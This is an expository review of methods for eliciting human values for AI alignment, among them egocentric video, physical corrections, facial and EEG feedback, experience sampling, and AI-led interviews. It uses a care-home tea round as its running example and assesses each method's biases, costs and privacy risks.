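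How often people do something is also a poor guide to whether they value it. Suppose a care home records 1,000 tea rounds, and staff pour for the residents in 950. A model trained to predict the next action would learn to predict that staff pour. But the staff might all think residents should pour for themselves, and pour for them only because there are two workers for 30 residents. The recordings would then show the effects of staffing and give a misleading picture of what staff value. EgoNormia avoids this mistake by asking annotators what the person in the video should do next, and checking separately whether the person did it. Its evidence about what is appropriate therefore comes from the annotators' judgement, and the video only supplies the situation.

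Other people's reactions can help distinguish a norm from a habit. If a worker pours without asking and a colleague frowns, the frown is evidence of a norm, even if most workers pour without asking. Current models make poor use of such evidence. *NormGym* (2026) tested models on working out local norms in simulated social settings. The models hardly ever revised their guesses about a norm after seeing how others behaved or what they punished. Training on related tasks raised the rate at which a model both finished its task and respected the norm from 0% to at most 13.7%, but it did not fix the failure to revise guesses.

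Reactions are also rare in ordinary footage because people mostly follow norms. Video therefore has roughly the opposite bias to text, showing far more courtesy than rudeness. Zhou and colleagues had to score the detection of violations separately, since a model could otherwise do well by assuming that everyone had behaved properly. No model scored above 0.589 on detecting violations.

Norms against doing something are even harder to capture on video, because when everyone follows them there is nothing to see. If nobody else uses a certain resident's chair, a recording made while that resident is out shows only an empty chair. The recording would look the same if people avoided the chair because it was uncomfortable.

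### Cost

Recording is cheap compared with fieldwork. Paying wearers $20 an hour for 3,650 hours would cost $73,000, slightly less than one year of an ethnographer's time at the salary assumed earlier. Equipment, recruitment and legal work would add to this. Watching all the footage once would take one person about 21 months.

The cost of annotation depends mainly on how much thought annotators put into it. EgoNormia's annotators took a median of 76 seconds and earned $0.40 per question, so 3,095 annotations cost only about $1,240. Li and colleagues' annotators spent 30 to 45 minutes on each clip. Giving all of EgoNormia's questions that much attention would take roughly 930 to 1,390 hours, or $18,000 to $26,000 at the $19 an hour its annotators earned. That is a trivial sum for a large AI company, and probably worth spending, because later reviewers disputed so many of the quick answers.

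### Who films, who judges and who is filmed

As in wearable ethnography, the people who wear the cameras can switch them off, so embarrassing moments are often missing. The cameras also don't film the wearer's own face. If a care worker wore the glasses, the footage would show the resident's expression but not whether the worker looked impatient. Footage from the resident's glasses would show the worker's face instead, and might support a quite different account of the same tea round. Some collections add a second camera to film the wearer from outside, which is more intrusive.

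The choice of annotators introduces another bias. Ego4D's footage comes from nine countries, but all 90 people who annotated EgoNormia lived in the United States. For clips from other countries, the "correct" answer is therefore what US residents think a person there should do. Recruiting annotators from each country, as Yerukola and colleagues did, would be an improvement.

The hardest ethical problem is bystanders' consent, because the person wearing the camera cannot consent for the cashier, the neighbour's child or the resident at the next table. Cury's team banned recording in public, but that rule would exclude shops and buses, where many norms between strangers apply. Ego4D blurred faces in much of its footage. Blurring partly protects bystanders, though an acquaintance might still recognise a voice or a kitchen. It also removes gaze and expression, two of the main reasons for using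 video.

Zhou and colleagues took their clips from publicly accessible websites. This saves the cost of filming but leaves consent to whoever posted the video. A market trader who appears in a traveller's video may not have agreed to be filmed, let alone to be used in a test for AI. Using posted videos also brings back some of the selection that always-on cameras avoid, because people post what they think others will watch. Markets and shops account for almost 30% of the questions.

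Simulated scenes such as Zhao and colleagues' avoid the problem because nobody is filmed. They are a reasonable way to test whether a model follows a known norm, but they cannot reveal a new one, since the designers must know a norm before they can build a scene around it.

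## What do corrections, gestures and brain signals reveal?

People react when a machine does something wrong, even if nobody asks for their opinion. They push it away, frown or roll their eyes, and their brains respond within a fraction of a second. A system that measures these reactions could learn from them without interrupting anyone. These methods record how one person responds to what a machine has just done, whereas video of a tea round shows how people treat one another.

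### Pushing a robot

Suppose a robot arm brings a resident her tea but carries the cup too high above the table, so she pushes the arm down. Robots that work near people usually give way to a push and then return to their planned path, because their software treats the push as a disturbance. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treated the push as evidence of what the person wants. Their robot scores each possible path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height, its tilt and the length of the path. A downward push increases the weight on staying low, and the robot replans the rest of its path.

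In a 10-person study, participants spent less time and used less force correcting this robot than an ordinary one. They rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary robot, but found it no more predictable. The researchers chose the goal and showed it to the participants, so the study tested whether people could convey a given goal, not whether the robot could discover participants' own goals.

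Someone who pushes a cup down may also tilt it by accident, and a robot that learns from every part of the push will wrongly learn that they like it tilted. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that the push changed most. In a test with 12 people, this worked better than learning from the whole push when both the height and the tilt were wrong, but the robot learned the height less accurately when only the height was wrong.

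The designers also choose which features the robot can learn about. If the resident pushes the arm away because she would rather fetch the cup herself, this robot can only learn about height, tilt or path length.

### Reading faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers could assume the participants wanted it to do well. Participants knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that a system would learn from them. A neural network then learned to predict what had just happened to the score from participants' facial expressions and head movements.

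Six of the researchers first tried a similar task, ranking the three kinds of event from people's faces. Five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically convincing margin. In a live test with 10 new people, the taxi used the trained network to work out from their reactions which events were good, and it beat random driving in nine sessions out of ten. Random driving is easy to beat, but nobody had told these people to teach the taxi.

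Facial expressions are ambiguous, however. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that people may react late or in anticipation. Their participants also sat in an isolated room with little to look at except the screen, whereas a care worker who grimaces near a robot might be reacting to something else, such as a sore back.

### From brain signal to reward

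When someone notices a mistake, including one made by a machine, the brain's electrical activity changes briefly. This change is called an error-related potential, and people have much less control over it than over their facial expressions. Researchers record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures tiny voltages through electrodes on the scalp.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a robot. They started from existing recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot, which sometimes made mistakes. The method has four steps:

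1. Software filters the raw signal, keeping frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second, and cuts it into two-second segments timed to what the robot did.
2. A small neural network, the decoder, learns to tell "error" segments from the rest. The researchers tested it on each person after training it on the other 11.
3. For each new segment, the decoder estimates the probability *p* that the person saw an error.
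4. The robot receives a reward of 1 − *p*. If the decoder estimates an 80% chance of an error, the reward is 0.2, and if it estimates 10%, the reward is 0.9.

The robot combines this with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions, and learns by trial and error to earn the highest total.

The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people. The task was to move a can past four obstacles with a simulated arm. Late in training, robots given only the ordinary rewards never succeeded, those also given the brain signal succeeded 39% of the time, and those given detailed rewards designed by engineers succeeded 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the last two results comparable, but a gap of 15 percentage points is large for that description.

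A more serious problem is that the brain recordings came from an earlier experiment, so nobody watched the simulated robot. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched a recorded reaction to each of the robot's moves. If a rule decided which moves should get an "error" recording, the judgement came from the rule, and the brain data only added noise. At best, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from a signal this noisy.

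*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up using the same recordings, varied the weight given to the brain signal. The robot succeeded 22% of the time without the signal, 37% with a moderate weight and 14% with the heaviest weight, which made it overcautious. In the first study, the heaviest weight tested had worked best. The right weight is still unclear because the two studies used different reward formulas and training times, and success varied greatly between runs.

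Other researchers measure blood flow at the front of the brain with a headband that shines infrared light through the skull. The headband tolerates movement better than EEG does, but its signal lags by five to seven seconds. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people as they watched or steered simulated agents, including a lunar lander and a robot arm. On a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, their models scored 67% at telling good performance from poor and 46% at distinguishing three levels of performance. The labels described how well the agent had performed, regardless of what the person thought of it.

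### Experiments in 2026

Researchers have since tried brain signals on tasks closer to everyday AI use. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed 10 people AI-generated images and asked whether they were satisfied with each one. The best decoder predicted their answers from EEG with 80.7% accuracy. When it detected dissatisfaction, a model rewrote the prompt and the system generated another image. The signal indicated only whether to try again, so the model had to guess what was wrong with the image.

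This accuracy is probably overstated. The researchers dropped images that participants rated differently the second time, which removed many of the hard cases. They also decoded brain signals from the two seconds just before the participant pressed a button to answer, and someone who cannot press a button would not provide that cue. The system is meant for people who cannot easily speak or move, but all 10 participants were healthy. Pressing a button is simpler and more accurate for anyone who can do it.

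Movement is a bigger problem in Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*. Twelve people watched an agent move through a maze and pressed a button whenever it disobeyed an arrow. The best decoder was 88% accurate when a tone agreed with what people saw and 82% when the tone contradicted it. But the researchers timed the "error" recordings to the button press, and the other recordings had no press, so the decoder may have learned partly to detect a moving finger.

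*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, a pilot study by Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), comes closest to decoding brain signals during ordinary conversation. Two people watched a cursor jump around a grid and silently judged whether each jump was acceptable. Decoders trained on their EEG recordings were 64% and 67% accurate, where anything up to about 56% could be chance. The researchers then applied the decoders while the same people talked with an AI system whose sentence endings varied in how expected they were. The decoders' output fluctuated throughout the conversation and showed no clear response to the words that should have affected it.

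None of these studies followed people through their normal day. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) used a gel-free headset to record programmers' brain signals while they worked with AI. Such headsets make everyday use more plausible but give noisier signals, and the sessions lasted only 20 minutes and took place in a laboratory. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes aligning large AI models with signals from brain regions involved in judging value, but does not test the idea.

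### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot show what a person values. Behaviour depends both on people's values and on how they turn those values into actions, which includes their habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting actions, so better sensors would not remove this more basic difficulty.

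If a care worker chooses to leave the teapot with a resident rather than pour her tea, at least three explanations fit that choice.

| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | How the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good planning | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| Perverse planning | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| Mere habit | 0 | 0 | Leaves the pot regardless of value |

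All three explanations predict A. Watching the worker for another year would not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever the worker does next. The proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any set of values fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable way of choosing.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a worker's behavior does not rule out absurd ones such as perverse planning. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that absurd explanations are among the simplest. Once a program describes everything the worker does, a short addition is enough to specify that the worker wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is probably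 longer because it must also describe the worker's biases, such as how badly they underestimate the time a task takes. They do show that reversing all of a person's values, along with the way they choose, makes an explanation hardly any longer.

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. AI researchers can build in assumptions too, so they don't have to start from behaviour alone. A common assumption is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, with the probability of each option proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, if the worker leaves the pot on 95 tea rounds out of 100, the value of leaving it is higher than the value of not leaving it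 by ln(95/5), or about 2.9.

This gives a definite answer only because the assumption rules out perverse planning and mere habit. If the worker leaves the pot only because a previous employer insisted on it, the estimate is still 2.9, and more tea rounds would make the researcher more confident in the wrong number. More realistic assumptions can allow for particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational. Whoever chooses the assumptions therefore brings some of their own values into the estimate.

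Looking inside the brain does not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who might be trying to win money or trying to lose it to flatter her opponent. Seeing the steps of her reasoning could settle the question, but only for someone who already knew what each step meant. Similarly, an EEG decoder learns what an "error" is from labels that researchers supply. In most of the experiments above, researchers could supply these labels because they had told or paid participants to want a particular outcome. They can't label a care worker's reactions this way when they are still trying to find out what the worker values.

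### Surprise, silence and calibration

Reactions are most useful for detecting quick disapproval that people don't voice. A resident who would never complain about a helpful robot might still tense up whenever it reaches for her cup. Because she does not choose this reaction, it is less open to social desirability bias than her answer to a question. But it would not show whether she objected to losing her independence, feared a scald or disliked the noise of the motor. It is also weak evidence of what she would want after thinking it over, or of whether she would feel the same next month.

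In brain signals, surprise can look like disapproval. Mihić Zidar and colleagues note that the response their decoder relies on grows with how far an event departs from expectations. One of their test sentences had someone eating soup and tasting "mold", a word that is unexpected whether or not the listener objects to it. A worker might be startled by a dropped spoon without minding it. The decoder could also miss disapproval. In a home where staff always rush residents through tea, a worker who disapproves of the rushing might expect a robot to do the same and so show no error response.

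The absence of a reaction is hard to interpret for another reason. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that implicit feedback contains no definite negative examples and comes from a biased selection of cases. Someone who does not react may be content or may not have been paying attention.

Brain signals also differ between people and from day to day. Santaniello and colleagues found that models trained on other people worked poorly on a new person. Adding a small amount of the new person's own data raised scores by 17% when the models distinguished two levels of performance and by 41% when they distinguished three. Each user would probably need a calibration session, and perhaps repeated ones. Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours of participants' time to collect 1,300 yes-or-no judgements, some of which they then discarded as inconsistent.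 The participants in these brain studies were mostly in their twenties or early thirties, so the decoders might work less well on an 85-year-old resident.

### The privacy of neural data

Error-related potentials are attractive because people produce them involuntarily, but this also makes them hard to keep private. Someone wearing an EEG headset cannot withhold a reaction from the recording the way they could decline to answer a question or put on a polite smile.

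The same equipment can also serve several purposes. Mihić Zidar and colleagues used EEG to estimate how hard people were working mentally and whether they agreed with something. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record facial reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, then use them to infer sensitive beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. The warning applies at least as strongly to brain signals.

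Consent to one use should therefore not count as consent to all of them. Santaniello and colleagues removed names from their recordings and released them publicly. They excluded two people from the analysis because of technical problems or because they did not agree to the release. Employees may find it harder to refuse than research participants do. A care home that gave staff headsets to train a robot could also use them to find out who was tired, or who silently objected to the manager's instructions.

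## What does asking people at random moments catch?

Experience sampling, which psychologists also call ecological momentary assessment, prompts people several times a day, usually on their phones, to report what they are doing, feeling or caring about at that moment. It is cheaper than a brain decoder, which can at best detect that someone objects to something. Asking people can also reveal what they object to, and it leaves them free not to answer. They can still hide whatever embarrasses them, but each question is about one recent moment rather than their life in general. A care worker who could not name any principle behind the way they serve tea may well be able to say what mattered to them during the last 15 minutes.

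### How the prompts work

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) used a typical protocol in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*. They asked 374 people in Poland to install an app that prompted them seven times a day for a week. The prompts came at random times between 9:30 a.m. and 9:30 p.m., at least an hour apart, and expired after 45 minutes. Participants first typed a description of what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes. They then said whether they had chosen the activity or whether another person or the circumstances had imposed it, and rated from 1 to 4 how important each of nine values had been to them during it. The values included enjoying themselves, avoiding danger and helping people they cared about.

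Random timing prevents participants from choosing which moments to report. The short window stops them from answering all the prompts from memory at bedtime. The open question captures activities the researchers had not thought of, and the ratings let them compare thousands of moments.

People who look back over a month tend to remember the striking events and fill in the rest from their general idea of themselves. They have much less to forget after 15 minutes. Like an always-on camera, random prompts capture moments that nobody would write up, but they also add the person's own account of what mattered. Skimina's participants reported eating, cleaning, riding the bus and lying on the sofa. The 45-minute window leaves some room for error, because a worker prompted during the tea round who replied half an hour later would describe the break that followed.

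Because each participant answers many times, researchers can separate differences within a person from differences between people. A single questionnaire might show that one care worker values residents' independence more than another does. Repeated prompts might show that the same worker cares about it on quiet afternoons but hardly thinks of it when two colleagues are off sick. This would help researchers tell the effects of staffing from what staff value, a problem that video leaves unsolved.

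People also use rating scales differently, so Skimina's team subtracted each person's average rating from every rating that person gave. A 4 from someone who averages 3.5 becomes 0.5, while a 4 from someone who averages 1.5 becomes 2.5. Without this step, people who call everything very important would dominate the results.

Patterns across a group may not hold for its individual members. *Capturing naturalistic thoughts using a precision experience sampling idiographic approach* reports this for the thoughts people have during different tasks. Collecting a lot of data from one person made that person's thoughts easier to predict.

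### Good and bad deeds

For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada at random moments, five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether, in the past hour, they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. If so, they described it in their own words. Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9% contained a moral or immoral event.

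About half of these events concerned care or harm. Fairness came next with 13.9%, followed by honesty with 12.8%. The researchers started from moral foundations theory, an influential list of basic moral concerns, and added honesty and self-discipline after reading what participants had written. A checklist taken straight from the theory would have had no separate category for honesty, the third most common concern.

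Participants reported their own good acts more often than their bad ones. Social desirability bias probably explains some of this gap. However, they also reported being treated well more often than being treated badly, and they had much less reason to hide bad treatment, so good acts may be more common. But participants were more than twice as likely to hear about an immoral act as a moral one. If writing resembles gossip in this respect, it too will overrepresent violations of values.

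The prompts also revealed a pattern that few people would notice in themselves. Participants who had reported a good act earlier in the day were more likely than average to report a bad one later, and less likely to report another good one. Hofmann and colleagues interpret this as moral licensing, in which a good deed leads people to relax their standards. Alternatively, people may find it easier to admit a bad deed after reporting a good one.

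This study could record only events that participants recognised as moral. A care worker who had just waited for a resident to pour her own tea, for example, would probably have answered "none of the above".

### Values in general and values at the moment

Skimina and colleagues avoided that problem by asking about values after every activity, however trivial. Participants reported 13,873 acts, and the researchers analysed 9,416 that people had chosen to do. Many of the results are unsurprising, which is reassuring. When people rated a value unusually highly while travelling by car or public transport, it was avoiding danger 44% of the time. While they watched television, it was enjoyment 49% of the time. During cleaning and laundry, it was most often helping people they cared about, at 36%, which someone watching a video of a person folding shirts might not guess.

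The researchers distinguish between a value trait, which a person holds in general, and a value state, which guides a particular act. People with a value trait don't act on it all the time, but they are more sensitive to situations that call for it. The care worker may value residents' independence all year, but that value becomes active only when there is a pot to pour, and perhaps only when there is time to wait. Value traits predict particular acts only weakly, so asking about the moment captures something that a questionnaire about general values would miss.

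A value that is active during an activity may not be the reason the person started it. In a separate survey of 703 people, Skimina's team found that those who exercised more tended to value excitement in general. But when the prompts caught people exercising, they more often gave high ratings to doing better than others, enjoyment and avoiding danger. Competition and the risk of injury may have brought the first and last of these to mind. Researchers therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether a high rating reflects what led someone to do something or what doing it made them think about.

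The ratings also omit what people gave up. The worker might rate helping a 4 without mentioning that the round would now finish late. Skimina and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not reveal such trade-offs. This is a serious gap, since what a person will sacrifice for a value is some of the best evidence of how much it matters to them. Also asking what the person could have done instead might help.

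Leaving out imposed activities, on the assumption that they do not reflect a person's true values, creates another gap. Participants described 4,254 acts as imposed, 31% of the total. Leaving these out would exclude much of working life, including the choices people make within imposed tasks, such as whether a worker doing the tea round for a manager waits while a resident pours.

### Only what is on the list

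A study that gives people a fixed list of values can detect only the values on that list. Skimina and colleagues took their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, but left out tradition because they assumed that people seldom pursue it in everyday life. That assumption is doubtful, because the same paper describes saying grace at meals as common in Poland, and tradition had one of the clearest links to behaviour in the survey of 703 people.

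None of the nine items covered letting someone else do things for themselves, so the care worker would have had to express this value through the nearest item, perhaps helping someone or doing what others expected. The ratings would look complete even though the most important value was missing.

People can also misread the items on the list. "Gain some advantage for yourself" was supposed to measure the pursuit of wealth and power, but participants rated it highly while eating, resting and sleeping. They probably took it to mean anything that did them good. "Help someone you did not know" scored highly during work, and the researchers suspect that participants understood it partly as doing what was expected of them. The researchers could spot these misunderstandings only because participants had described what they were doing in answer to the open question.

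An open question about what mattered would avoid the fixed list, but researchers would have to classify thousands of short answers. Hofmann's team asked an open question about moral events, and honesty came up in the answers. But open questions also require people to put their values into words, which is difficult, and someone typing on a phone between tasks is unlikely to try very hard. Using both kinds of question seems sensible.

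### Rare events

Random prompts catch frequent events well but miss most rare ones. Each of Hofmann's participants received 15 prompts, each covering the previous hour. A 30-day month has 360 hours between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., so something that happened to a participant only once in those hours had about a 4% chance (15/360) of being covered by a prompt.

The prompts were much more likely to catch common events. They covered 5 of the 12 daytime hours each day, so the chance of missing a daily event on all three days was (7/12)³, or about 20%.

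| How often the event happens | Chance that 15 one-hour windows catch it at least once |
|---|---|
| Once a day | 80% |
| Once a week | 18% |
| Once a month | 4% |
| Once a year | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the event is brief and happens at a random time of day, that the windows don't overlap, and that the person answers every prompt. At the study's median response rate of 80%, the chance of catching a monthly event falls to about 3%. Skimina's week of prompts is also likely to miss rare events, because 49 prompts, each about the past 15 minutes, cover just over 12 hours.

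A large sample partly makes up for this. If all 1,252 participants had one such event a month, the study would collect about 50 reports of it, enough to estimate roughly how common it is. But it would miss the event for about 24 out of 25 people, which matters to anyone who wants to learn what a particular person values. Prompting people every day for a month would raise the chance of catching a monthly event to only 42%.

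Random prompts can miss rare events that make people notice values they had overlooked, such as a manager's ban on residents pouring their own tea. Researchers can ask participants to report whenever something important happens, but participants then have to recognise its importance at the time. Asking them at the end of the month about their most difficult decision would catch more of these events, but would bring back the memory errors that the prompts were designed to avoid.

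### Who skips prompts, and when

Participants miss some prompts, which can bias the results if they skip certain kinds of moment. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, studied this with 592 people in Germany, who answered 78.2% of 26,750 prompts. Participants' phones also recorded data such as location, surrounding noise and app use, so the researchers knew something about the moments when people did not answer.

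The researchers used this information, along with surveys and earlier answers, to predict whether a person would answer a given prompt. Given one answered and one missed prompt chosen at random, their best model ranked the answered one as more likely to be answered 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the improvement over guessing came from participants' past behaviour in the study, since people who had often answered tended to keep answering. Without data on past behaviour, the figure fell to 59%. People were more likely to answer at home or at work, and less likely on trains, in cars or after a noisy hour.

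Personality and mood made little difference to whether people answered prompts, which is encouraging for the method, though the evidence on mood is weak. People can't report their mood at a prompt they skip, so the researchers used the mood from the last prompt each person had answered, possibly hours earlier. They also sent prompts only when participants were already using their phones. The study therefore provides little evidence about moments when people aren't using their phones, such as when a care worker is holding a teapot in one hand and a resident's arm in the other.

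Researchers can correct for some gaps. If people answer less often on trains, and their phones record when they are on trains, a statistical model can adjust for it. Correction is harder when people skip a prompt because of what they would have had to report. Someone in the middle of a marital argument may well ignore the phone, and the researcher will not know about the argument. If care workers skip prompts whenever they have just lost patience with a resident, the data will overstate how patient they are.

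Sending prompts only when people are likely to answer would raise the response rate but lose the benefit of random timing. It also wouldn't reach people who never join. Reiter and Schoedel point out that someone with a demanding job may be less likely to take part in such a study, and less likely to answer if they do.

### Does asking change the answer?

Asking people the same questions dozens of times can change their behaviour or answers, an effect called reactivity. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) tested for this in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* by randomly assigning 313 students to three or nine prompts a day for a week. Students' mood did not change systematically. Their emotional clarity, meaning how easily and confidently they could say what they felt, rose by 0.28 on a seven-point scale. If prompting caused the rise, nine prompts a day should have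 raised clarity more than three, but the researchers found no reliable difference.

The experiment had no group without prompts, so the rise could have another cause. The students may also have become used to the questions, since the measure asked how easy and certain their mood ratings had been. Most of the earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues review found no sign that repeated questions changed pain, stress or negative feelings, but a few found increases in alcohol use, misuse of prescription drugs or suicidal thoughts among teenagers.

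The experiment did not ask about values, but reactivity to questions about them seems plausible. Someone who is asked 49 times in a week how important it was to help people they care about may start to notice when they are not helping. This would be a source of error for a researcher measuring what people valued beforehand, but it could be useful to one who wants people to become aware of values they had never noticed, as long as the questions did not create those values.

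The quality of the answers can also decline. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews several warning signs. Among 706 American adults, the time taken to answer a prompt fell by 32% over a week. In another study, the share of answers given too quickly to be careful rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts, the same number Skimina's participants received. People may also come to understand a question differently after answering it many times. Some studies find that people report stronger feelings in their first few answers than later, but a comparison of several studies found little consistent evidence of this.

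Stone and colleagues chose these findings to illustrate what can go wrong, and they say the problems do not occur in every study. Faster answers may just reflect practice. Stone and colleagues cite one comparison of self-reports with objective measurements that found faster answers but little change in quality. On balance, the evidence supports keeping studies short and checking for careless answers, but gives little reason to distrust the method as a whole.

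### Cost

Experience sampling is cheap. Skimina's participants each received a voucher worth about $20 for three rounds of data collection. Even if the full value is counted against the first round, the vouchers cost roughly $7,500, or 54 cents per reported act, excluding the wages of the research assistants who recruited participants. At that rate, the cost of a year of an ethnographer's time would buy almost 150,000 reports, though each would contain only a line of text and some ratings.

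Answering seven two-minute prompts a day would take participants about a quarter of an hour, but the interruptions may be worse than the lost time, particularly for someone helping a frail person to drink. The method doesn't require filming bystanders, but participants may still describe residents or colleagues who never agreed to take part. Young people with smartphones are the easiest to recruit. Skimina's participants had an average age of 24, and 79% were women. The prompts in that study stopped at 9:30 at night, when a care home's night shift would be starting.

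### Little use in AI so far

No developer appears to have published an AI system trained or tested on momentary reports of values. The closest work concerns emotions. Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026) built a system to predict how pleasant and how intense people's feelings were from short texts they wrote about themselves over time, and tested it on 1,737 entries from 91 people. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) used the same kind of data and found that language models could infer a person's current feelings from the text, but that the person's recent ratings explained short-term changes better. If the same is true of values, repeated ratings would contain information that a model could not get from writing alone.

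Larger projects rely on other sources. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained mainly on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and experiments. Chiron infers 109 psychological characteristics, including values, and predicts what individuals will answer or choose. Its predictions were 50% accurate on average, compared with about 40% for leading general models. From this training data, Chiron could learn a good deal about how people differ, but probably much less about how one person's priorities shift between a quiet afternoon and a busy one.

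Models that lack such information can stereotype people. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) found that AI agents given only a fixed social profile exaggerated the differences between groups and understated the variety within them. Giving the agents a memory of life events made their answers change over time more like real people's. The data came from Understanding Society, a long-running British household survey, so they track change over years rather than hours. Real group differences can be subtle. Hofmann and colleagues found that, in daily life, liberals mentioned fairness somewhat more often and conservatives mentioned loyalty somewhat more often, but they describe these differences as a matter of nuance.

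*Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) explores using a language model to adapt the prompts people receive, which might allow a follow-up question when someone gives an interesting answer. The risk is that the prompts would mostly cover values the model had already learned from text.

Nobody has tested models on momentary values, and a shortage of data is not the full explanation. Hofmann's team made its data public, and its 13,240 reports are plenty to test a large model, though far too few to train one. Researchers could give a model a participant's reports from the first two days and ask it to predict those from the third. With data like Skimina's, they could ask the model which value would matter most to a person during the next activity, and check whether it does better than always naming the value that person rates highest on average.

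## Can an interview draw out values a person has never put into words?

In an interview, each question can build on the last answer, whereas someone answering a prompt on a phone types a line and goes back to work. Follow-up questions matter for tacit values because people often begin with a slogan. If asked what mattered at work, the care worker who leaves the teapot with a resident and a colleague who pours every cup would probably both mention treating residents with respect.

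### Getting past slogans

An interviewer can get past a slogan by asking about a particular past choice. They might ask the worker to go through last Tuesday's tea round and describe what they noticed as they put the pot down. The worker may remember watching the resident's wrist, checking that the tea was not scalding, and standing where she would not feel hurried. The colleague who pours the tea would find it hard to invent such an account.

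People seldom volunteer this kind of detail. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) classified what 571 people in Germany told an AI interviewer about migration. Whichever party people supported, claims and judgements made up just over half of their statements, and anecdotes only about a tenth. Migration invites more opinions than an everyday topic like tea, but an interviewer who wants to hear about experiences still has to ask for them.

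Another technique, which psychologists call laddering, is to ask repeatedly why something matters. The worker might first say the resident likes to pour. Asked why that matters, the worker might say it is one of the few things she still does for herself, and then add, when asked again, that they would hate to have everything done for them. Asking why once more might produce only "independence is important", which is another slogan, so the most informative answer often comes partway through. People also tend to give a reason when pressed for one, whether or not it guided what they did.

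If the worker cannot think of an example, the interviewer can ask about someone they admire. For instance, the interviewer could ask who they would want on the tea round if their own mother lived there, and what that person would notice. The worker then doesn't have to praise themselves, but the answer describes an ideal that they may not live up to.

There is little evidence on which technique works best. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, studied 343 interviews from 14 research projects to see which answers contributed to the published findings. Follow-up, direct and indirect questions drew the most useful answers. Answers were also more useful when people explained why something mattered to them personally. However, an AI model did the scoring, and opening questions were bound to score badly because interviewers don't use them to produce findings.

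### Moral Graph Elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built all three techniques into a chatbot. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has a language model interview people and record on a card what each one values. Participants then judge which values are wiser, and the result is meant to guide the training of AI systems.

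The method uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

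To find such criteria, the chatbot asks what a person pays attention to when making a choice. It then checks whether paying attention to these things is part of living well for that person or just a means to an end. The method's final definition of a value is a set of non-instrumental criteria that someone often uses together in one kind of situation. On the tea round, checking that there are enough cups is instrumental, but noticing whether the resident looks pleased to have poured may not be.

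People are not used to describing their values this way, so the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had four questioning strategies.

| Strategy | When the chatbot uses it | What it might ask the care worker |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually first | What do you pay attention to when you choose to let a resident do something herself? |
| Underlying good | The person gives a slogan or rule | What good thing does the rule "respect residents" protect? |
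| Personal history | The person cannot answer | When did you last act on this, and what did you notice? |
| Role models | The person has no story to tell | Whom do you admire for this, and what would they notice? |

The resulting values card has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. One card from the study, "Igniting Curiosity", came from a question about a boy who refused to do his homework. Under this card, ChatGPT should spark curiosity in the user and help the user spark it in others. The things to attend to are moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

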